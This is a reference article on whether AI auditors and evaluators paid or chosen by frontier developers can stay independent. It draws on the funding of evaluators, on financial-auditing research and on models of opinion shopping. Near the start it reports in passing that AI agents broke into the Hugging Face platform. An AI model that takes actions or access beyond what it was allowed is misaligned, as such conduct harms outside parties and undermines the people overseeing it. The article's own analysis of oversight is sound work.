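# Independence and capture of AI auditors paid by the developers they assess

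## Who audits AI developers, and who pays for it?

In AI auditing, people outside an AI company check its systems, its safety measures, or its claims about either. Audits mainly concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals that develop frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Most auditors come from small non-profits and start-ups. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, and the consulting company Accenture entered the field in September 2026.

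Independent testing of AI models is a recent practice. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. The work drew little attention outside the industry until the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not intended. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon backed the idea. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

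No settled rules determine who pays outside auditors of AI developers, what they may see or to whom they report. The developer usually picks its own auditor and sometimes pays it too. Financial auditors have worked under the same arrangement, known as the client-pays model, for generations. A long-standing worry is that an auditor that depends on the company it examines may come to serve that company, and may present choices about how much risk the public should bear as technical findings.

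### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator typically gives the system a set of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, perhaps looking for a dangerous skill such as hacking or for misconduct such as lying. The result can be a measurement without a verdict. For example, in its best-known work, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need.

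An audit assesses whether a company lives up to a claim or meets a standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must also have deep and secure access to non-public information. Evaluations can therefore form part of an audit, but a test score alone cannot establish whether a company does what it claims.

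Certification adds a formal certificate that customers and regulators can rely on without reading the evidence behind it. Evaluators also seek certificates for themselves. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is working towards one under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Audits and certificates are both forms of assurance, which is meant to give others justified confidence that a system or company meets stated requirements.

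In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks readers not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release the models, and it lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. By that standard, much of the outside work on frontier models is still evaluation rather than auditing.

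Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, divides outside assessors by the kind of work they do. Some generate facts, for instance by measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Others analyse evidence that the company has already gathered, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris thinks the skills differ enough that one organisation perhaps should not do both, and he suspects outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts that matter.

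His distinction bears on independence. If a test uses a public method on a model that anyone can obtain, a doubtful reader can rerun it, so who paid the tester matters less. But a reviewer of confidential evidence may publish a conclusion that rests on facts missing from the report, which leaves the reader little to go on except the reviewer's word. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult.

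An older classification sorts checks by who does them. First-party checks are the company's own, such as the tests OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in a deal with the company, as when a hospital group tries out a chatbot before signing a contract. Third-party checks come from an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer, as with METR's review of the sabotage report. The term "third party" describes only the examiner's position in the transaction, so a third-party examiner may still lack independence from the developer.

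### Five powers a developer may hold

An AI developer can hold at least five distinct powers over its auditors, including paying them. Public debate about AI auditing tends to focus on the money.

A developer may choose its own auditors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* noted in October 2026 that experts have questioned the independence of reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies decide who carries them out. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors it had chosen: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A developer that can choose its auditors can also replace them, which allows opinion shopping, the practice of picking or changing an auditor to get a more favourable conclusion.

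A developer may pay its auditors. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that the company admitted when announcing the deal that pooled or government money would be better. Free use of a model that other customers pay for is also a form of payment.

The developer may set the scope of the audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's agreement with METR, which limits the first phase to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. METR decides what to look for within that run. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, has a narrower brief at Anthropic, where it is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. A report with a narrow scope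 can be accurate and still leave out questions that are awkward for the developer.

The fourth power is control over access, which covers time as well as documents. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to evaluate it for five business days but received four, as NPR found in its disclosures. AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Access can also be generous. Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and a view of internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models remain off limits. Outsiders like these, who work inside the developer with access close to that of its staff, are called embedded evaluators.

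The last is publication control, the power to approve, redact or block what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval before they publish anything. METR is in the highest tier, where Anthropic can demand redactions but cannot veto findings. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

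A developer can hold some of these powers without holding all of them. Developers pay METR nothing for its assessments, but they may still hold the other four powers over its work. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with the company concerned. The other three had no company involvement, and all dealt with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and an outsider who wants to see an unreleased version of one has to ask the developer for access.

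### Independence, capture and depoliticisation

Financial auditing has long distinguished independence in fact, which is freedom from influence on the auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that would make a reasonable observer suspect such influence. An honest auditor who owns shares in the client may be independent in fact but not in appearance. An auditor with no visible ties can still slant a report to win the next contract. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly regulate appearances because those are all that outsiders can observe.

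Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list the ties that can compromise an AI assessor's independence. An assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer. Its staff may hold equity in the developer, receive bonuses linked to its results, or hope to work there later. Equity is more likely to be a problem than in most industries because many of the qualified people once worked at these companies and often cannot sell their shares for some time. Anthropic adopts part of this list as its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

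Capture is a lasting shift in an overseer's conduct towards the interests of those it oversees, so a single lenient report does not amount to capture. Money can cause the shift without a bribe, and so can access, career prospects or shared ways of thinking, which are hard to police in a field where evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of people.

Depoliticisation, the removal of a matter from public choice and dispute, is a separate danger. It can happen, for instance, when a matter is treated as purely technical. Suppose an evaluator measures how often a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The frequency is a technical finding, but citizens may reasonably disagree about what frequency is acceptable, who should carry the remaining risk and who should decide. A report stating that the model "falls below the threshold" can hide these questions. Experts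 who settle them as though they were technical provide technocratic assurance, and even an auditor whom nobody has captured can do this in good faith.

### The evaluators and their money

The field is small enough to fit in one table. It covers the organizations mentioned most often in accounts of the market, with unresolved points marked "not established". Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes that group's tests, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the position of the government institutes.

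| Body | Legal form | Source of money | Kind of work | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations and grants; a small contract with the European AI Office; no money from AI companies, but free model use | Capability evaluations, reviews of developers' risk reports, incident investigations | METR |
| Apollo Research | Not established | Generally asks clients for fees at market value; other income not established | Tests for deception, scheming and sabotage | Apollo Research |
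| Transluce | Non-profit | Not established | AI research; embedded assessment at OpenAI | NPR, Mowshowitz |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Not established | Tests of biological capabilities; review of part of Anthropic's risk report | NPR, Reuters |
| Faculty | Business owned by Accenture | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Adversarial testing, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | CNBC |
| Irregular | Private company | Not established | Security testing of AI models | – |
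| Vals AI | For-profit start-up | Investors ($40 million round in August 2026); customers not established | Benchmarks for industry-specific tasks | CNBC |
| Large accounting firms | Mostly partnerships | Client fees | Financial audit and advice; any safety audits of frontier developers not established | – |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government bodies | Public funds | Tests before release, where the developer allows them | Transformer |

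An auditor's legal form is a weak guide to its independence, because a non-profit can still depend on fees from the companies it tests. Public funding does not remove every dependence either. The British state funds AISI, but AISI relies on companies for access to unreleased models, and according to Transformer it could not properly check the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

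Sums that are large for evaluators are small for the industry they examine. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months (CNBC, 2026), more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. The comparison is inexact, since a commitment may cover several years and the donor may not yet have paid. METR's previous large funding increase came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). METR still employs fewer than fifty full-time staff, while the developers it studies employ thousands.

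Commercial evaluators are also growing. Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly thirty during 2026 and announced its $40 million funding round in the same month as METR's fundraising. Its investors will expect a return, which has to come from customers who buy evaluations or benchmarks. The company's incentives depend heavily on whether those customers are mainly AI developers or businesses that use the developers' models, since a business choosing between models wants to know their faults.

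The largest funding arrangement also has the most visible conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share alone would be at least $200 million a year if spread evenly. This is investment in the field, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic pays Accenture's fee out of this money or separately. Accenture is large enough that it need not depend on one client's payments. But it also promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in businesses under a separate commercial relationship, which makes it somewhat like a second party, however its contract describes it. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release.

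Goodfire, one of the four groups that OpenAI chose in November, shows how assessment can come to resemble consulting. Its researchers study the internal workings of models, and their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own staff, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The work may well make models safer, but it gives the public little assurance, since that would require the findings to reach people outside OpenAI.

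### To charge or not to charge

METR and Apollo Research, the two evaluators with the fullest published policies, have reached opposite conclusions about payment.

METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. In its best-known case of 2026, OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR accepted no payment. Its money comes from foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individual donors, pooled philanthropic funds, the British AISI and the European contract. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Why donate?* repeats this rule. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described an earlier, looser version in an undated post, which said the organisation was open to gifts from individual employees of the developers, provided that senior decision-makers did not give and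 such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept access and model credits from developers. Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and running an AI agent through many hours of tasks uses a great many tokens. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied them free of charge. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the subsidy covers more than testing the donor's own product. In one report, quoted by NPR, METR disclosed that free use of the products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It maintains that it keeps autonomy over its research methods.

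The case for this position is that a developer cannot respond to a harsh report by withholding payment. METR may lose tokens and future access, but it can still pay its staff. One weakness is that the amount of scrutiny not funded by developers depends on what donors will give. Barnes describes staff growth as the main constraint on METR's work, and METR has to recruit people whom AI companies would pay very highly. Another weakness is that donors may favor certain results. A foundation that gives money because it fears a loss of control over AI may welcome an alarming result more readily than a reassuring one, which would bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a paying client.

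Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Until better mechanisms exist, it generally asks its clients to pay a market price. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments outside the evaluation contract from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating it.

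These rules prevent the crudest ways of buying a result, but no contract can guarantee that a client will come back after an unfavourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, put the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" But fees could support far more evaluators than philanthropy has so far, and a body with many paying clients may fear losing one of them less than a poor non-profit fears losing access. Apollo's approach therefore looks most defensible in a market with many buyers, whereas at present only a handful of companies build the models that matter most.

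Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, one of several proposals for ending auditors' financial dependence on the developers they assess. Until such a system exists, it pays Accenture itself. In September 2026 it was also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which, according to CNBC, planned to use their own money. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving METR's team access similar to that of an employee.

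### An institute for auditing the auditors' trade

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, aims to develop standards for AI audits and to create demand for them among insurers, investors, large buyers and governments. Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, co-founded AVERI in 2025, and it launched publicly in January 2026. It plans some pilot projects but does not intend to become an auditor with regular clients. Its staff helped to write AEF-1, which Brundage regards as a "bronze standard", a start towards something more demanding.

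At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough to cover fourteen staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The named funders are Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company and two individuals, Geoff Ralston and Craig Falls. No donor supplies a majority of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free credits to use their models.

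AVERI also accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, whereas METR now refuses gifts from employees of those companies. Brundage told Kahn that such donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. AVERI does not routinely judge their employers, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be for an evaluator. Two of AVERI's institutional funders have a more direct interest in its success. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. Fathom, a policy non-profit, promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government would license to verify AI developers or their systems. It helped draft language for a bill in the US Congress that provides for IVOs.

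## How can payment by the audited firm bias an audit?

A company that pays for its own audit can reward a favourable report by rehiring the auditor and punish an unfavourable one by hiring another. It can also choose a lenient auditor from the start or buy other services from the auditor. Even without such actions, the auditor may have the company's wishes in mind. Most research on these influences concerns financial auditing, where listed companies in the United States have had to pay outside auditors to examine their accounts since the 1930s.

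### The cost of losing a client

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites studies showing that companies become more likely to change auditors after a critical report. An auditor who expects this has a reason not to write one, and the reason is stronger when the client is harder to replace. *Client confusion*, from Smith School of Business, recounts that auditors were once quite willing to drop clients because they had more work than they could manage. Since the mid-1970s, auditors have outnumbered clients, and governments have let them advertise and solicit one another's clients, so commercial pressure has grown. An evaluator of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients and may be unable to replace one it loses.

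Auditors' pricing can add to the pressure. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that an auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Auditors competing for the client therefore bid below cost for the first year and recover the money from later fees, a practice known as low-balling. If the client dismisses the auditor before it has recovered this money, the auditor makes a loss on the whole contract. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve of this kind. Moore and colleagues report some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give in to a client, but they also cite work that suggests the opposite.

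A small model shows how the fear of dismissal weighs against the fear of exposure. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that an auditor has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it. Let:

- m be the yearly margin that the auditor earns from the client, meaning fees less costs;
- d be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar due in a year;
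- q be the probability that an adverse report leads the client to dismiss the auditor, when a clean report would not;
- p be the probability that a false clean report later comes to light;
- L be the auditor's loss if it does, through fines, lawsuits and the departure of other clients.

An auditor that is dismissed loses its yearly margin m in every later year. With a yearly discount factor d, those margins are worth dm + d²m + d³m + … = d·m/(1−d) today. If an adverse report leads to dismissal with probability q, its expected cost to the auditor is q·d·m/(1−d), while a false clean report that leads to a loss L with probability p has an expected cost of p·L. An auditor that cares only about money will report the fault only if p·L is larger.

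If m = $1 million, d = 0.9, q = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the margins at risk are worth $9 million, and a 50% chance of losing them has an expected cost to the auditor of $4.5 million. Since the chance of exposure is only 5%, the loss from exposure, L, must exceed $90 million to deter a false report. Many auditors do not have $90 million to lose. Exposure could completely ruin a firm worth $20 million, but the expected cost would still be only $1 million.

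Doubling the chance of exposure would halve the required loss to $45 million. Reducing q to zero has a far larger effect, because it removes the cost of an adverse report, so any penalty that has some chance of being applied is enough. This can happen when someone other than the client chooses next year's auditor, which is why some proposals would assign auditors at random. A multi-year contract also lowers q, but only until renewal approaches.

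The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which make real auditors more honest than the formula suggests. It also leaves out factors that make them less honest. Moore and colleagues stress that the loss from an adverse report is immediate and nearly certain, whereas exposure is uncertain and may be years away. People who must choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble, so the real threshold for L may be higher than $90 million. Individuals can also have stronger incentives than their firm does. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but the career of the partner in charge of that account may suffer badly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the evidence linking decisions to hire and fire auditors with audit quality is only indirect.

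### Other services and future jobs

An auditor may earn more from selling a client other services than from auditing it. By 1999, the major American accounting firms got 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profits from services other than auditing. In the model, such services increase m. If the auditor also makes $3 million a year from consulting for the client, and would lose both contracts together, m rises to $4 million and the cost of an adverse report rises to $18 million. L must then exceed $360 million. Accenture has a tie of this kind to Anthropic, because it evaluates Anthropic's models and also promotes its tools to businesses, but the strength of that tie depends on sums that cannot be worked out from the model.

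Researchers disagree about how much consulting fees have biased financial audits in practice. Moore and colleagues cite three studies that suggest a bias, but they call the conclusion controversial and cite six others on that point. The effect is hard to isolate, partly because clients who buy a lot of consulting differ from other clients in many ways. When the SEC, the American securities regulator, held hearings on the matter in 2000, industry lobbyists replied that nobody had produced a single audit tainted by consulting. Moore and colleagues compare this argument to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. The comparison is a fair reply to the lobbyists, but it does not show how large the effect is.

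Individual auditors who hope to work for the client later have a similar reason to be agreeable. This incentive is harder to regulate than consulting because it does not appear in any contract.

### Choosing the mildest of several honest auditors

Letting the client choose its auditor can also bias an audit, even when every auditor reports exactly what they believe.

Honest auditors differ in how strict they are. Suppose a client can choose among n of them, knows how strict each one is, and picks the mildest. If each auditor's strictness is independent of the others' and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that all n are stricter than a given level x is (1−x)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected strictness of the mildest, 1/(n+1). This is 1/2 with one auditor, 1/5 with four, and 1/10 with nine.

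Competition between auditors therefore weakens the audit, whereas buyers in most markets hope that competition will improve the product. Rules on integrity do not help much. An auditor can refuse payments that depend on the result, as Apollo Research does, and exclude staff who own shares in the client, but still win the contract because its standards, though sincerely held, happen to be the lowest on offer.

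The example assumes that the client knows exactly how strict each auditor is, which is an exaggeration. A developer that can only guess will sometimes choose a strict auditor by mistake, although it will learn from published reports and from working with an auditor once. A developer that controls publication can avoid guessing by commissioning several confidential assessments and releasing the mildest, and the same formula applies. If it must publish every assessment it commissions, this version of opinion shopping no longer works.

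### Bias that auditors do not notice

An auditor can also come to see the evidence the way the client would like, without any calculation about fees. Moore and colleagues call this "moral seduction". People with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and they generally believe they are being fair. An auditor also knows what the client hopes to read. Psychologists have found that people shift towards the known views of those they must answer to, and think more self-critically when they cannot guess what their audience wants.

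Small concessions may build on one another. In the authors' example, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. A year later the client slightly breaks the rules, and an objection would cast doubt on the auditor's earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did earlier. The authors offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 became the best-known audit failure of its time. An evaluator who reviews successive models for the same AI developer could make similar concessions, since objecting to a new model could cast doubt on earlier reviews.

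*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments that looked for unconscious bias. In the first, 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms judged five hypothetical cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the others. They also valued the companies slightly more generously, but that difference could have been due to chance.

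An eight-point gap is modest, but the experimenters did little to produce it. No real client was present, no fee was at stake and nobody had to defend an answer. The participants also had reason to be careful, because all had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and they signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

People seem more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one of their own, and auditors mostly approve or reject what the client has prepared. To test whether this contributes to bias, the researchers also had some participants work out the correct accounting before seeing the company's version. This made no detectable difference. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect reviewers of AI developers' risk reports from bias by asking them to write down their own view first, though a single experiment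 on accounting cases cannot rule the idea out.

The second experiment separated the effect of money from the effect of working for somebody. It put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. After advising their principals, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They could earn a bonus for coming close to the estimate of a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

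Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the outcome, and some the chance of further business at the principal's discretion. The form of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates, but it did affect their advice. Agents who hoped for more business endorsed the principal's own figure only 17 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for the other agents, and two thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the figure further in the principal's favour. A third experiment varied how well agent and principal knew each other, which also had no significant effect on the private estimates.

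These results suggest that a fixed fee, or perhaps no fee, may leave much of the bias in place if assessors feel they are working for the developer. Payment may still add to the bias. The second experiment had only 56 agents, split across two roles and three forms of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The payments were also only a few dollars, and no participant risked punishment for a wrong answer, whereas an auditor with a large contract and a professional licence has more to gain from bias and more to lose.

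If the bias is unconscious, larger penalties will do less than the model implies. A higher L discourages lying, but auditors who sincerely believe a mistaken report will not expect a penalty. The agents in the experiments could earn money by being accurate and still could not correct their bias.

### When reputation restrains an auditor

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that an auditor sells credibility. A favourable report from a firm known to be pliable is worth little to the client, so an auditor should value its reputation above any single contract. In the standard form of this argument, due to DeAngelo, an auditor caught cheating for one client would lose the business of its others, so the future fees from those other clients act as a bond for good behaviour. On this view, large auditors should be more independent than small ones. In terms of the model, L grows with the number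 of other clients while m stays the same.

Some evidence supports the argument. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors treat clients that are large relative to the office that handles them, where the temptation to be lenient should be strongest. Among companies in potential financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. Larger clients in general also made less use of accounting adjustments that allow managers to manipulate earnings. The paper attributes both patterns to auditors' concern for their reputation, presumably because a large client's failure attracts more attention.

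Averages like these leave room for extreme exceptions. Arthur Andersen had a famous name, many clients, and an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards. The firm's leaders overruled that group on Enron, and Andersen lost its reputation and its clients.

*The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) uses a formal model to show how heavily the reputation argument depends on its assumptions. It divides auditors into "reputable" and "disreputable" ones, who differ only in what lenders believe about them. A client in bad condition may offer the auditor a bribe, which in practice could be a consulting contract. The model assumes that if such a client fails, an investigation always exposes a false report and the auditor must leave the industry. The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor would accept is therefore the probability of failure multiplied by the value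 of the auditor's future fees. With yearly fees of $1 million, a discount factor of 0.9 and an 80 per cent chance that a bad client fails, the auditor would refuse any bribe below $7.2 million.

For reputation to keep auditors honest, reputable auditors must charge more than the others, since the extra income is what they stand to lose. They can do so only while they are scarce. As their number grows, the premium eventually shrinks until the honest part of the market can no longer sustain itself. McLennan and Park conclude that reputation needs a barrier to entry, which is hard to reconcile with hopes for a large and competitive market in audits. In their model, companies that are confident of their condition also pay for a reputable auditor, while weaker ones go to auditors who can be bribed. Lenders understand this and charge the weaker companies more.

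AI auditing meets these conditions poorly so far. In the economists' model, a company's failure leads to an investigation that reveals the truth, but a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may never cause visible harm, or may do so only long after the report. Outsiders who cannot see the confidential evidence will also struggle to tell an evaluator's mistake from bad luck. Most importantly, someone has to reward the developer for choosing a strict auditor. In finance, lenders do this by offering better terms, and AVERI hopes that insurers and large customers might do it for AI. But if an evaluator's other clients are developers who would also prefer mild reports, the risk of losing their business gives the evaluator no reason to be honest.

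Private auditors do poorer work when they have conflicts of interest, according to earlier research cited in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares audit arrangements in nine industries to draw lessons for AI. The paper advises evaluators to avoid such conflicts and to be open about their clients and funding. Readers need to know who paid for a report to allow for possible bias. But Stein, Gandhi and colleagues also expect the most independent assessors, such as public bodies and academics, to be slower and less flexible in some cases.

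### Paying auditors to look harder

An auditor can please a client without suppressing any findings, simply by not looking hard enough for problems. Testing a new AI system thoroughly requires expensive tools and scarce staff, and a cheap audit may find nothing. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024, *Journal of Physics: Complexity*) examines how a government could pay private auditors of AI companies to do better when it cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

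The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the government requires every company to use an auditor. Each auditor first chooses whether to be high or low quality. In the main version, a high-quality auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a low-quality auditor catches none but earns one unit more. The companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. They are racing for a large prize, and an unsafe company moves faster but risks a disaster. If caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a high-quality auditor.

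The model uses evolutionary game theory. Auditors and companies tend to copy peers who earn more, but occasionally try something new at random. From the chances of each change, the authors calculate how much time the market spends in each combination of behaviours over the long run. They focus mainly on what they call the "dilemma zone", where society would gain if companies were safe but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

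A flat payment to every auditor would not change anything, because low-quality audits would still be more profitable. The paper compares two alternatives. "Adversarial" incentives pay a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. "Vigilant" incentives pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Its formulas give the following earnings per company when the payment is 1.2 units.

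| Companies' behaviour | Adversarial: high-quality auditor | Adversarial: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Companies that adapt to their auditor behave well when the auditor is good, so a good auditor pays for its tools but catches nobody and never collects a bounty. Under vigilant incentives, the same auditor keeps its payment because it has deterred unsafe behaviour, while a low-quality auditor must return its payment.

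In the simulations, adversarial incentives led auditors to stop investing in quality, and companies in the dilemma zone remained unsafe. Vigilant incentives led many auditors there to choose high quality and made companies safer. Some auditors still lapsed because, once every company has become safe out of habit, a careless auditor keeps the full payment and saves the cost of good tools (first row of the table). This lets unsafe behaviour return. In a mixed scheme where bounties made up 20 per cent of the incentives, the benefit of the vigilant part disappeared.

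Bova and his co-authors also compared private auditors with a government regulator that detects unsafe companies equally well. The regulator did better inside the dilemma zone, where it eliminated unsafe behaviour. Outside the zone, it kept slowing companies down even when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed, while private auditors mostly stopped. Bova and his co-authors count this as an advantage of private auditing, but that depends on how likely and how large AI disasters are. When they included large harms to outsiders, overregulation was no longer an important concern.

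Under the vigilant scheme, the government has the difficult task of discovering independently what its auditors missed. If it can't, it cannot take any money back, and the scheme becomes the flat payment, which changes nothing. The results also depend on the industry having many companies. The benefits were weaker with ten AI companies than with fifty, and frontier AI has fewer than ten serious competitors.

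The model's largest limitation on the question of payment is that it omits capture. Companies in it cannot choose a milder auditor, promise an auditor more work or offer its staff jobs. Their fees enter only as part of a fixed profit for each type of auditor. According to the paper, real AI companies can be expected to pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably. This would increase the extra profit from poor auditing, and once that extra profit exceeds the government's payment, even vigilant incentives no longer make good auditing worthwhile.

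## Does who pays the auditor change the findings in other industries?

Companies choose and pay their own inspectors in many industries besides finance, including food, timber and clothing. Governments do some inspections themselves, such as those of nursing homes. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audit systems by Raji, Xu and colleagues, notes that whether the auditor is public or private typically determines whether the audited party pays. If payment biases auditors, those who depend on the company for income should report fewer faults than others who examine the same thing. Researchers have tested this prediction in several markets, once with a randomised trial.

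### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required an annual environmental audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires a certified private auditor and pays it directly. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor that files false reports. Despite these rules, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most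 common type, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for some plants and left it alone for others. Their final sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They had chosen 233 of these at random for new rules, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010:

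- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

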